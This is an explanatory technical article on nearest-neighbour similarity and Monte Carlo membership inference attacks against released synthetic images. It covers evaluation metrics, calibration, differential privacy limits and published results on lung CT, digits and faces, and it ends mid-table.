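# Nearest-neighbour similarity attacks on synthetic images: when a released dataset reveals its training set

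## How synthetic images can reveal which real images trained the generator

Synthetic images are pictures that a generative model produces after training on real ones. Andrei, Constantin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* that patients typically agree to the use of their scans for their own care but not for research at large. A hospital with thousands of lung scans therefore often cannot share them, but it can train a generative model on them and publish several thousand of the model's images instead. Outside researchers can then train diagnostic software on realistic lung images without receiving any patient's scan.

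A generative model may copy images from its training set, and a nearest-neighbour similarity attack checks for this one real image at a time. The attacker already has a real scan, the *query image*, and finds the closest synthetic image in the *release*, the fixed set of synthetic images that a hospital has published. If the match is unusually close, the attacker concludes that the query image is a *member*, meaning a real image that was in the training set. A real image that was not in the training set is a *non-member*.

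An attacker who already has a person's scan can still learn something new by showing that it was in the training set. The lung scans behind the ImageCLEF contest come from about 8,000 tuberculosis patients. Anyone who shows that a person's scan belongs to that collection has learned that the person had tuberculosis, even if the slice looks fairly normal, as some do. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *GAN-Leaks*, note more generally that membership in a medical training set may reveal a patient's disease history. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, count reliably identifying even a few people in such a set as a privacy violation.

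### The generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random numbers, called the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Training pushes the generator towards images the discriminator cannot tell from real ones, and developers normally throw the discriminator away afterwards.

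A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which compresses each training image into a short code, with a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. The developer generates new images by feeding random codes to the decoder.

A diffusion model learns to remove varying amounts of noise that its developers have added to training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over dozens of steps.

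Any of these kinds of generator can be conditional. A conditional generator also takes an input that steers what the image shows, such as a class label, a text prompt or a segmentation mask.

In every case, training rewards output that resembles the training images. If those images are few, or if training runs for too long, the model can store particular images and later output near-copies of them, which is called memorisation. Diffusion models are especially prone to it because they are trained to restore individual images. A similarity attack depends on memorisation, because if the generator has learned only what lungs look like in general, its output should be about as close to scans outside the training set as to scans in it.

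### From a query image to a verdict

The attack in its simplest form has four steps.

1. Pass the query image x through an embedding network f, a trained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers (its embedding). Images that the network treats as alike get embeddings that lie close together.
2. Do the same for every image g in the release.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the query's embedding and each of the others, and keep the highest value: **s(x) = max over g of cos(f(x), f(g))**. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
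4. Answer "member" if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ, and "non-member" if it does not.

The image g that gives the highest value is the nearest synthetic neighbour. Other distances can replace the cosine, but Pang and Wang (2023) compared it with three alternatives in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* and found it the best in most settings. None of the four steps depends on how the generator works, so the attack is *generator-agnostic*. *PEARL* (2026), a framework for evaluating synthetic educational records, treats this kind of nearest-neighbour test as the standard screen for synthetic data, but warns that passing it does not guarantee protection against stronger attacks.

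The threshold τ is hard to choose. An attacker who knows how the hospital built its generator can imitate the process. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025), a study of synthetic behavioural-health records, does this by producing many synthetic datasets with the target record in the training data and many without it, then choosing the distance that best separates the two groups. An attacker without that knowledge can score some images that cannot be members, such as scans made after the release, and set τ above nearly all of their scores.

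### Two ways to score an attack

Suppose an attacker tries two embeddings on six scans, three of them members. The similarities are invented.

| Scan | Member? | s(x), embedding 1 | s(x), embedding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| B | yes | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| C | yes | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| D | no | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| E | no | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| F | no | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The most common summary is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three members and three non-members make nine pairs. Under embedding 1, each member scores higher than E and F but lower than D, so the member scores higher in six of the nine pairs and the AUC is 0.67. Under embedding 2, scan A scores higher than all three non-members, B higher than two and C higher than none. That makes five of the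 nine pairs and an AUC of 0.56, so embedding 1 looks better.

Suppose the attacker will accept no false accusations. The threshold must then be just above the highest non-member score, which belongs to D in both columns. Under embedding 1, the threshold must exceed 0.93, and the attack identifies no members. Under embedding 2, it must exceed only 0.80, and the attack identifies scan A, which scores 0.98. The *true positive rate* (the share of members identified) at a *false positive rate* (the share of non-members wrongly flagged) of zero is therefore 0% for embedding 1 and 33% for embedding 2, which reverses the AUC ranking.

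The two measures disagree because the AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones too lax for an attacker to use. Embedding 1 gives all three members a modest advantage, but the non-member D also scores high, which undermines the attack at strict thresholds. D could be a nearly empty slice, which would resemble many synthetic images whether or not it was a member. Calibration is meant to correct for this by accounting for how close an image would be to the synthetic images in any case. Embedding 2 is nearly useless on B and C but identifies the one scan that the generator copied.

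An attack's overall accuracy doesn't show how many training members it can identify with few false positives. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack on an image classifier that was right about 60% of the time but identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They also describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is barely above 0.5, but the breach is total for the people it identifies. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports two attacks with almost the same AUC, about 0.81, on models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One identified 2.76% of members at a very low false positive rate, and the other identified far fewer.

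Strict thresholds matter even more when members are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are members. An attack that catches half the members at a false positive rate of 5% correctly flags 50 people and wrongly flags 495. An attack that catches only a tenth of the members, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, flags 10 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so a positive result from it is far more reliable. Evaluators need many non-members to measure such a low rate, since 0.1% of 1,000 non-members is a single image.

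### Membership inference, copy audits and dataset inference

In membership inference, an attacker starts with a real image and searches the released synthetic images for close matches. The attacker needs nothing else from the hospital.

A copy audit searches in the opposite direction, from each synthetic image g to the closest image in the training set. It flags g as a copy if their similarity, the maximum of cos(f(g), f(x)) over all training images x, is above a threshold. *LCMem* (Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz, 2025) uses this rule to filter generated images. The audit requires the training set, which the hospital has but an outside attacker does not, and an attacker who had it would not need the attack. Outsiders can run copy audits when the training data are public, and *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found copying by the image generator Stable Diffusion this way.

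Dataset inference identifies which collection a generator learned from, but not whether any particular image was in it. The investigator needs candidate datasets to compare. Because the test can average over many images, it may identify the collection even when the signal is too faint to show whether a single image was used. *Have I Seen You?* (2026) identified the synthetic dataset used to train each of 11 face recognition models, and in 54.5% of cases also identified the real dataset behind the synthetic one. If a hospital openly names its patient cohort, dataset inference reveals nothing new, but membership inference, which tests whether a particular image was used, is just as damaging as before.

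A copy audit that finds no near-copies is weak evidence that a release hides which images were used in training. Training images may still be slightly closer to the release than other real images are, and an attacker can exploit that difference over many images. Matches can also mislead, because some are coincidental. In *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which studied tables rather than images, nine synthetic records matched real records that the generator had never received. Both problems call for held-out data, meaning real records from the same source that were not used in training. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) gives the usual rule that synthetic data should be no closer to the training data than fresh real data are.

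The 2026 ImageCLEF contest ran both tests on contestants' sets of 5,000 synthetic lung slices, with held-out patients as the control. One set came from a flow-matching model (a close relative of diffusion models) that a team at Georgia Tech had trained without privacy protection. In the copy test, its images were on average about 15% closer to the training slices than to the held-out ones. In the membership test, the organisers' leakage score for the set converts to an AUC of about 0.80. A reader who saw only the 15% figure could easily underrate the risk.

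The organisers also report a patient-level measure, which may overstate leakage. They average each training patient's slices into one embedding, assign every synthetic image to the nearest patient, and count the patients who receive at least one image. The share was 99% for the Georgia Tech model, and Andrei and colleagues read such values as near-complete leakage of patient identity. But 5,000 varied images spread over 149 patients would probably reach almost all of them even if the generator had copied none, and the measure makes no comparison with held-out patients. The only entry with low coverage, 16%, also had the images that looked least like real CT.

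### What the attacker can reach

In the hospital's case, the attacker sees only the released images. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2025) calls this the "no-box" setting. The attacker cannot query the generator and does not know its design, but may have a reference set of other real records from the same population. The hospital decides how many synthetic images to release, and if they don't include a near-copy of a given scan, the attacker cannot generate more images to find one.

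An attacker with unlimited samples, for instance from a website that produces a new image at every click, can keep drawing until a near-copy turns up. According to Pang and Wang, earlier attacks of this type need 100,000 samples for their best results, which is practical with a GAN but slow with a diffusion model.

Control over the input shortens the search. An attacker who can choose the latent code can adjust it until the output comes as close as possible to the query image. An attacker who can write prompts can enter the query image's own caption. Pang and Wang did the latter with versions of Stable Diffusion that they had trained further on just 100 captioned face photographs, and reached an AUC of 0.93 or better, while two attacks that relied on a limited number of samples stayed at about 0.50. (A hundred images is a very small set, and the attack weakened as they enlarged it.)

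An attacker who has the model's weights, its internal numbers, doesn't need output images. *Balancing Fidelity, Utility, and Privacy in Synthetic Cardiac MRI Generation* (2026) tests membership by checking whether a model restores noisy training images more accurately than noisy unseen ones. An attacker who has only the published images can't run this test, because it requires the model.

The names for these levels are confusing because papers use them differently. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, use "black-box" for an attacker who can only collect samples blindly, whereas Pang and Wang's black-box attacker writes the prompts. Assumptions about the attacker's background knowledge also vary. According to *ReMIA* (2026), studies commonly assume the attacker has the release, extra data from the same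 population and the untrained model, which is enough to train imitations of the generator. Ward and colleagues object that a publisher can defeat such attacks by keeping the generator's design secret. That is a fair reason to study attacks that use only the release, but the failure of one is little evidence that the same generator would be safe behind a public prompt box.

### What counts as alike

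The formula for s(x) leaves the embedding f open, and the choice decides which matches the attack can find.

Pixel distance compares two images point by point, usually as the square root of the average squared difference. It needs no embedding and can identify exact copies, but it also gives a small distance for any two nearly uniform images. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) found that blurry, single-coloured pictures dominated the supposed copies identified this way, even after a correction designed to prevent this. Pixel distance is also unreliable when an image has shifted slightly. In *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, by Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), three experts sorted 8,780 pairs of real and synthetic brain scans into exact duplicates, near-duplicates and unrelated pairs. The structural similarity index, which compares local patterns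 of brightness and contrast, reproduced the experts' labels with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94% when the scans were perfectly aligned. The score fell to 30% after flips, slight rotations and changes of contrast.

Perceptual distance is meant to rate two images as close when people would find them alike. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) showed that the internal features of image-recognition networks track people's similarity ratings much better than older formulas do. Such a distance tolerates a little blur, but it does not distinguish copies from images that only look similar.

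Semantic embeddings such as those from CLIP, a network that maps pictures and text into a shared space, capture what a picture shows. They place two unrelated photographs of a dog on a beach close together. This helps with finding pictures on a theme but hinders this attack, because every image in a release of lung scans shows the same thing.

Copy-detection embeddings follow a stricter rule. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) count two images as copies only if both derive from the same original, however much someone has blurred, rotated or written over it, so two photographs of the same dog taken a second apart do not qualify. Pizzi and colleagues also found that strengthening the part of the training that pushes neighbouring images apart made their network better at detecting copies but worse at recognising what the images showed.

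Even this may be the wrong rule for patients, since a new picture of the same person can be as revealing as a copy. Dombrowski and colleagues compared methods on five datasets of faces, skin lesions and chest scans. Pizzi's copy detector separated degraded copies from unrelated images with an AUC of 0.996, but scored only 0.749 at recognising a different image of the same person. ArcFace, a face-recognition method that learns from identity labels, scored 0.871 and 0.956 on the same two tasks. CLIP did worse than both on each task, at 0.856 and 0.695. An attacker who finds no copies may therefore still have missed new images of people in the training set.

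Synthetic images may also contain no detectable trace of individual training images. In the membership part of the 2026 ImageCLEF contest, teams received 10,000 synthetic slices from a GAN and had to identify which of 2,140 real slices had been in its training set. Every entry did slightly worse than chance. The organisers' own entry, which relied on distances to the nearest synthetic images in a general-purpose embedding, was right 49.7% of the time. The organisers suggest that the embedding was poorly suited to CT scans or that the GAN had generalised well enough to leave no trace of individual slices, but the result cannot distinguish between these explanations.

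### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure: adding or removing any one training record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. It follows that every membership attack, whatever its access and whatever its embedding, obeys

**true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ**

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can identify at most 2.7% of members. This limit rises quickly with ε. The Georgia Tech team also trained a version of its lung model with differential privacy, at ε = 5.64 and δ = 0.00001, by limiting the influence of each training image and adding noise to the updates. At these values, the share of members an attack can identify is at most about 281 (e^ε) times its false positive rate. An attack could therefore still identify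 up to 28% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and at 1% the bound no longer limits the attack.

Actual attacks may be much less successful than the bound permits, and in practice the protection reduced the AUC of the organisers' membership attack from about 0.80 to 0.69. The images got no worse by the contest's quality measure. This is surprising because Dombrowski and colleagues regard differential privacy as impractical for high-resolution images, given the damage to quality. The team's explanation is that limiting each image's influence also reduced overfitting in a large network. One model of small 256 × 256 slices is not enough evidence to settle the disagreement.

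The bound is even weaker for patients, because differentially private training in its standard form protects single images. The contest's 10,000 training slices came from 149 people, an average of about 67 each. The guaranteed ε grows in proportion to the number of records being protected together, so a guarantee that is already loose for one slice is meaningless for the person it came from.

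## Counting generated digits close to a query image

Some of the earliest evidence on similarity attacks comes from small pictures of handwritten digits. *Reconstruction and Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau, 2019) introduced an attack that counts how many generated images are close to the query image. It is called the Monte Carlo attack, after the general method of estimating a probability by drawing random samples. It works on any generator an attacker can sample from.

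The attacker draws n images from the generator, picks a distance d and a radius ε, and computes

**f(x) = (number of generated images g with d(g, x) ≤ ε) / n**

The fraction f(x) estimates the probability that the generator's next image will be within ε of x. A generator that has memorised x should produce near-copies of it more often than near-copies of a similar image from outside the training set, so a high f(x) suggests that x was in the training set. If 30 images out of a million are within ε, f(x) is 0.00003, and the exact distances of the other 999,970 don't affect the score.

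### Why distant images get no weight

Hilprecht and colleagues also tried a kernel density estimate, a standard method that weights every generated image, with the weight falling smoothly with distance. It did no better than guessing, probably because an ordinary handwritten 7 has many generated sevens in its wider surroundings, whether or not it was in the training set. The weighted sum therefore mostly measures how ordinary the 7 is. Memorisation adds a few images very close to it, but they make little difference to the sum.

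The kernel estimate also converts distance into weight differently from the Monte Carlo attack, so its failure doesn't prove that the distant images were the cause. A cleaner test changes only the radius. Hilprecht and colleagues ran one on a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale digits. The attack had to identify which of two sets of 100 images came from the training data. It was correct about 60% of the time when the radius admitted 1% of all pairs of query and generated images, and about 95% of the time when the radius admitted only 0.1%. Against a GAN, accuracy was around chance with the 1% radius and between 72% and 75% with a 0.01% radius.

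### Measuring distance and setting the radius

The attack used three distances, all simpler than the learned embeddings that later work relies on.

The most successful distance measure uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a collection of images varies most. The attacker replaces each MNIST digit's 784 pixels with its positions along the top 40 directions, then takes the straight-line distance between two digits' positions. To keep the training images from influencing the distance, Hilprecht and colleagues computed the directions from MNIST's official test images, which they used for nothing else.

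A second distance compares histograms of oriented gradients. To compute them, the attacker divides each picture into cells and records which way the edges run in each cell. The third distance, used only for colour pictures, compares how many pixels fall into each range of colour, regardless of where the pixels are.

The attack identified the MNIST autoencoder's training set in 99.75% of trials when it used principal components and in 83.5% when it used oriented gradients. Against the GAN, it succeeded in about 75% and 64% of trials, respectively.

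Under the best rule for choosing the radius ε, the attacker finds the distance from each of the 200 query images to its closest generated image and sets ε to the median of those distances. Exactly half the queries then have at least one generated image within ε, and the attacker labels those 100 as members.

Under this rule, an image with one generated neighbour inside the radius gets the same label as an image with fifty. The label depends only on the distance to the nearest generated neighbour, so the best form of the Monte Carlo attack is a nearest-neighbour test with an unusual threshold. Hilprecht and colleagues noticed something similar when a variant that also weighted each neighbour by its distance gave identical results.

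The threshold also depends on exactly half the queries being members, which a real attacker would rarely know. Someone with a single scan has no batch from which to compute a median.

### From 60% on one image to near certainty on a hundred

Hilprecht and colleagues trained each generator on a random 10% of a dataset, a small share chosen to provoke overfitting. For MNIST, they used 6,000 digits from its training set as members, which left the other 54,000 available as non-members. They did the same with Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each trial compared 100 members with 100 non-members.

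With ten million samples from the MNIST autoencoder, the attack labelled 59.8% of single images correctly. In the same 20 trials, it always identified which set of 100 images had been used for training. With one million samples, it did about as well, at 59.9% and 99.75%, and it took about seven minutes on a rented machine and cost about ten cents. LOGAN, an earlier attack that uses a GAN's discriminator or an imitation of it, did not clearly beat guessing on these digits.

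A figure of 59.8% is nearly useless for deciding whether one person's image was in the training set. Of 100 images the attacker flags, 60 are members and 40 are false positives.

The attack identifies the training set much more reliably than it identifies individual training images because it needs only a majority. It picks whichever set supplies more of the 100 flagged images. If images were flagged at random, each set would supply 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The real attack flags 59.9 members on average, which is 2.8 standard deviations above 50. It picks the wrong set only when the count falls below 50, which happens about 0.3% of the time under a normal distribution. The predicted accuracy of 99.7% almost exactly matches what Hilprecht and colleagues observed.

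For sets of M images and a single-image accuracy of p, the margin in standard deviations is roughly **(p − 0.5) × √(8M)**. An attack with half the edge over guessing therefore needs four times as many images to be equally sure. The formula treats the images as independent, and it holds up fairly well when the generator has more training data:

| Share of MNIST training images used | Single-image accuracy | Set accuracy, predicted | Set accuracy, observed |
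|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (6,000) | 59.9% | 99.7% | 99.75% |
| 20% (12,000) | 57.1% | 98% | 94.75% |
| 40% (24,000) | 50.8% | 59% | 57.5% |

The sets in the last row still held only 100 images, so the result doesn't show that 24,000 training images made the generator safe. If the remaining edge of 0.8 percentage points is real, sets of about 11,000 images would restore 99% accuracy, and an auditor with the whole training set would have more than enough.

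*Dataset Inference* (2021) proves a result of this kind for a simple linear classifier. As the training set grows, the accuracy of a guess about one record falls towards 50%, but a test that uses the entire training set doesn't become less accurate, because the extra records make up for the weaker signal in each. In the paper's example with 50,000 training records, the single-record guess is right about 53% of the time, while the full-set test is wrong about once in 10²⁶ attempts.

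Later attacks on much larger image generators show the same gain. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) query Stable Diffusion with reworded captions and compare the results with the suspected image. The attack's AUC is about 0.66 for one image and above 0.95 for sets of 30. In *CDI*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025) report that a data owner with as few as 70 images can establish with more than 99% confidence whether a diffusion model was trained on their data.

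### Why sets suit an auditor

Hilprecht and colleagues imagined a regulator who suspects that a company trained a generator on data it had no right to use. The regulator compares some or all of the suspected images with others from the same source that the company never had. The complete training set isn't necessary, since 100 of the 6,000 training digits were enough in the experiments. If the company did not train on the suspected images, the test should pick the suspected set only half the time, so the regulator repeats it on different subsets and checks whether it picks that set more often.

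A snooping neighbour or insurer typically has one picture of one person, so they can't average over several. This limit protects people less when they contribute many pictures. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that sets of 5 to 10 items were sometimes enough to establish membership in models that process both images and text, and warns that such a small set may belong to a single patient. The CT slices in the ImageCLEF contest averaged 67 per patient. At a single-image accuracy of 59.9%, the formula gives 99% for sets of that size. The true figure would be lower, perhaps much lower, because neighbouring slices of the same lungs are nearly alike and don't provide independent evidence.

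The auditor's comparison is sound only if both sets are independent draws from the same distribution. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) states this condition formally. Hilprecht and colleagues met it by splitting one dataset at random, but it is much harder to meet outside a laboratory. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) that an accuser usually can't meet it for a large commercial model. Pictures made after the model's training date were certainly not in the training set, but they also differ from older pictures in subject and style, and the test may detect that difference instead of membership. The accuser also can't retrain the model without the disputed data to measure how often the test would give a false alarm.

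This objection is much weaker when a hospital audits its own generator, because the hospital can hold out randomly chosen patients before training.

### Why the attack nearly failed on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, single-image accuracy fell to 51.3% against the GAN and 51.8% against the autoencoder, even with 120 principal components instead of 40. Set accuracy was 65% and 72.5% respectively. Colour histograms gave chance-level accuracy throughout.

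Both generators produced pictures so blurry that Hilprecht and colleagues could not make out real objects in them. An attack that looks for near-copies has little to find in such output. It does not follow that the models had forgotten their training images. LOGAN, with access to the GAN's discriminator, labelled 97.6% of single images correctly. A second attack by Hilprecht and colleagues passes the query through the autoencoder itself and checks how faithfully the model rebuilds it, and this was right 98.5% of the time. The networks had retained a great deal about individual photographs, and almost none of it was visible in random samples. (The same rebuilding attack still identified 98.5% of the sets for the MNIST autoencoder trained on 24,000 digits, where counting neighbours had nearly stopped working.)

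Bad samples can't be the whole explanation. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) ran the Monte Carlo attack on a diffusion model, which makes far better pictures, trained on half of CIFAR-10's training images. The attack was right 50.5% of the time. The paper suggests two possible reasons. The training set was large, with 25,000 photographs against the 10% subsets of earlier work, and the model's output was only slightly closer to the members than to the non-members, scoring 9.66 and 9.85 on a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images. A generator that makes good pictures can produce near-copies of its training images, but it must also tend to do so for the attack to work.

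### A million draws and a fixed release

The digit results assume an attacker who can keep sampling. Suppose a generator produces an image within a small distance of some memorised digit once in 100,000 draws. A million draws would contain about ten near-copies, but a release of 6,000 images, the same size as the training set, would have about a 6% chance of containing any.

The median rule adjusts to a small sample by widening ε until half the queries have a neighbour. But a wide radius admits images that are merely similar, which lowered accuracy in the test of different radii. With a very wide radius, which admitted 10% of pairs, accuracy was poor and did not improve beyond 3,000 samples. It was still rising at a million samples when the radius was narrow enough to admit only 0.1% of pairs. An attacker needs a very large number of images to use a radius narrow enough to reveal memorisation.

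The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST generators were also conditioned on a label. An attacker with a handwritten 7 could generate only sevens, so about ten times as many of the samples would be useful. But someone who downloads a fixed release gets whatever mix of labels the publisher chose.

The amount of protection a small release gives is less certain than this reasoning suggests. *Synthetic is all you need* (2023), which studies tables of personal records, assumes that a publisher will normally release about as many synthetic records as there were real ones. It conjectures that releasing fewer would weaken its attack but make the data somewhat less useful, and does not test this. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) proves that for linear generators, which are far simpler than any image model, publishing even infinitely many synthetic records can still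 reveal significantly less than publishing the generator.

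## The nearest generated face and a correction for easy images

On handwritten digits, the Monte Carlo attack did best when it reduced to a nearest-neighbour test. In *GAN-Leaks*, Chen and colleagues apply that test to photographs of faces and add a correction for images that would lie close to a generator's output whether or not they were in its training set.

### From a probability to a nearest neighbour

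The attacker wants to estimate the probability that a query image x was in the training set. Chen and colleagues assume that this probability is proportional to P_G(x), the probability that the generator would produce x, because training pushes the generator's output towards the training images.

A GAN produces images without assigning them probabilities, so the attacker has to estimate P_G(x) from k generated images, g₁ to g_k, with a sum of kernels:

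**P_G(x) ≈ (1/k) × [exp(−L(x, g₁)) + … + exp(−L(x, g_k))]**

L is a distance, and each generated image contributes an amount that shrinks exponentially as its distance from x grows. If the three closest images are at distances 2, 5 and 6, they contribute 0.135, 0.007 and 0.002, so the nearest supplies 94% of their sum. Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the largest term. It depends on the query only through the distance to its nearest synthetic neighbour, which leaves a very simple rule:

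**answer "member" if the smallest L(x, gᵢ) is below a threshold**

They saw almost no difference when they put more terms back, but the shortcut depends on the scale of the distances. At distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the same three images would contribute 0.82, 0.61 and 0.55, and the nearest would supply only 41% of the total. The kernel estimate that Hilprecht and colleagues tried on digits probably performed poorly because its kernel fell too slowly.

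### Why a likely image need not be a member

The assumption about P_G(x) fails for a generator that has learned its subject well. If a generator had learned exactly how faces vary in the population and retained nothing specific to its training images, the attack's AUC would be 0.5, because members and non-members are random draws from that population and would have the same distribution of P_G(x). A plain, front-facing portrait would score high even if the generator had not trained on it, and a member in an odd hat would score low. The attack can only detect the extra probability that a generator gives to its training images.

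Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, use one-dimensional data to illustrate the problem. The generator's output has a small peak at 4, which could come from one memorised record or from a real cluster in the population. An attacker can't tell which from the release alone and needs some knowledge of what real data look like.

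### Calibration with a second generator

Chen and colleagues get that knowledge from a reference generator, which the attacker trains on other images of the same kind. The attacker measures the query's distance to the nearest output of each generator and subtracts:

**calibrated distance = distance to the target's nearest output − distance to the reference's nearest output**

A low value suggests membership. The invented distances below show how this can reverse a wrong ranking.

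| Portrait | Member? | Distance to target's output | Distance to reference's output | Calibrated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | no | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Cluttered background | yes | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

The cluttered portrait is the training-set member, but the plain portrait has the smaller raw distance to its nearest generated face. Any face generator would produce something close to the plain portrait, and the reference generator gets slightly closer than the target does. The cluttered portrait is hard for both generators to match, but the target gets much closer to it than the reference generator, which never trained on it. Subtracting the reference generator's distance from the target's therefore gives the cluttered portrait the lower value and ranks the two portraits correctly.

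Chen and colleagues also derive the correction from Bayes' rule. The attacker compares how well the target reproduces x with how well generators trained without x would reproduce it, averaged over all possible such generators. Nobody can train them all, so Chen and colleagues assume that these generators would be similar and use one. They also assume that half of the query images are members, and the best threshold changes if the share is different.

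Subtracting the distances is equivalent to dividing one kernel term by the other. Van Breugel and colleagues later treat the method as a special case of a more general density ratio.

The quality of the correction depends on the reference data. For the release-only attack, where the attacker has only generated images, Chen and colleagues trained the reference on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a separate collection of photographs. If a query shows a kind of face or background missing from that collection, the reference will reproduce it badly, and the query will look like a member even if it is not. An attacker who calibrates with lung scans from another hospital's scanner would have the same problem.

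### The distance and the number of generated images

The full distance L is a weighted sum of the squared difference between pixels and a perceptual distance called LPIPS. In the attacks that steer or inspect a face generator, the pixel term has a weight of 1 and LPIPS a weight of 0.2. The LPIPS weight is zero in the settings for the other attacks, so the release-only attack apparently used only pixel distance.

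Pixel distance would be a poor choice for most photographs, since a small shift can ruin the comparison. CelebA, the collection of about 200,000 face photographs used in the experiments, is unusually well suited to it because the faces are already aligned by their landmarks. Chen and colleagues cropped them and shrank them to 64 × 64 pixels. The later *Data Forensics in Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with *GAN-Leaks*, replaced pixel distance with cosine distance between a classifier's features, but this improved the attack only slightly.

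Chen and colleagues set k, the number of generated images available to the attacker, to 20,000, about the size of their largest training set. That is a realistic size for a release, whereas the attacks on digits used up to ten million samples. Against one GAN trained on 20,000 faces, the calibrated attack had an AUC of 0.51 with 64 generated images, 0.54 with 20,000 and 0.55 with 100,000. An attacker limited to a fixed release of 20,000 images would therefore have done almost as well as one with 100,000. But the attack barely worked on this GAN at any k, so the result doesn't show how much a small release would protect the training set of a generator that copies heavily.

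### Small training sets and near-perfect attacks

The number of training images mattered far more than the number of generated ones. Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of GAN on CelebA subsets of different sizes. The progressive GAN starts with tiny images and adds detail in stages, while WGAN-GP uses a more stable training objective. The AUCs below are for the release-only attack without calibration.

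| Training images | Progressive GAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|
| 64 to 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Up to 512 images, the attack ranks members above non-members almost without error. By 20,000 it is hardly better than guessing.

Because k stayed at 20,000 throughout, the attacker had about 39 generated images for each training image at 512, but only one for each at 20,000. Part of the fall could come from this thinner sampling. Chen and colleagues also ran an attack that uses the generator's weights to search for the closest image it can make, which doesn't depend on k in the same way. Its AUC on the progressive GAN fell along nearly the same path, from 0.99 at 512 training images to 0.83 at 2,048 and 0.55 at 20,000, so most of the decline must come from weaker memorisation. But a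 hospital that trained on 512 scans and released only 512 images would give an attacker far fewer images to search than the 20,000 used for the table.

A study of copying in newer GANs supports the link to memorisation. In *When do GANs replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022) used standard procedures to train BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on subsets of 200 to 30,000 images of faces, flowers and bedrooms. They generated 1,024 images from each trained model and found the closest training image to each by pixel distance, which counts only nearly exact copies. Both GANs copied when the training set was small, although earlier work had found little memorisation in GANs trained in the normal way.

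In the formula Feng and colleagues fit, the copied share falls exponentially with the complexity of the training set, a measure of how many independent ways the images vary. Complexity grows with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling of the training set cuts the copied share by a constant factor. This decline is slower than exponential in size, although Feng and colleagues describe the share as falling exponentially with both size and complexity. The factor differs between datasets, so no single number of images is safe for every subject.

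Their formula can also predict the copied share from a single small subset, with a median error of about 4.6 percentage points, though the error was about 12 points for BigGAN on faces. A hospital could in principle use the formula to estimate how many scans it needs before training the final model.

### Poor images do not show that a model forgot

Chen and colleagues tested two more GANs, each trained on 20,000 faces. DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, and VAEGAN combines a GAN with a variational autoencoder. Both made visibly worse pictures, and the release-only attack reached an AUC of only 0.50 or 0.51 on them. Chen and colleagues suggest that if a generator can't represent some faces well, its images will be far from those faces whether or not they were in the training set.

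That explanation is plausible, but the comparison hardly tests it. On the two better GANs, the same attack scored between 0.51 and 0.53 with training sets of the same size. Feng and colleagues also found that people's ratings of image quality can follow a U-shape as the training set grows. The pictures look good when the GAN copies, get worse when there are too many images to copy and too few to generalise from, and improve again when there are enough to generalise from. Good pictures can therefore come from either copying or generalising.

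VAEGAN is a stronger reason not to assume that a model with poor images is safe from attack. It produced the worst images of the four models, but was the easiest to attack once the attacker had its weights. The table gives the AUC before and after calibration, with 20,000 training faces and each person's photographs either all in the training set or all out of it.

| Generator | Generated images only | Control of latent codes | Generator's weights |
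|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.59 → 0.68 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.64 |
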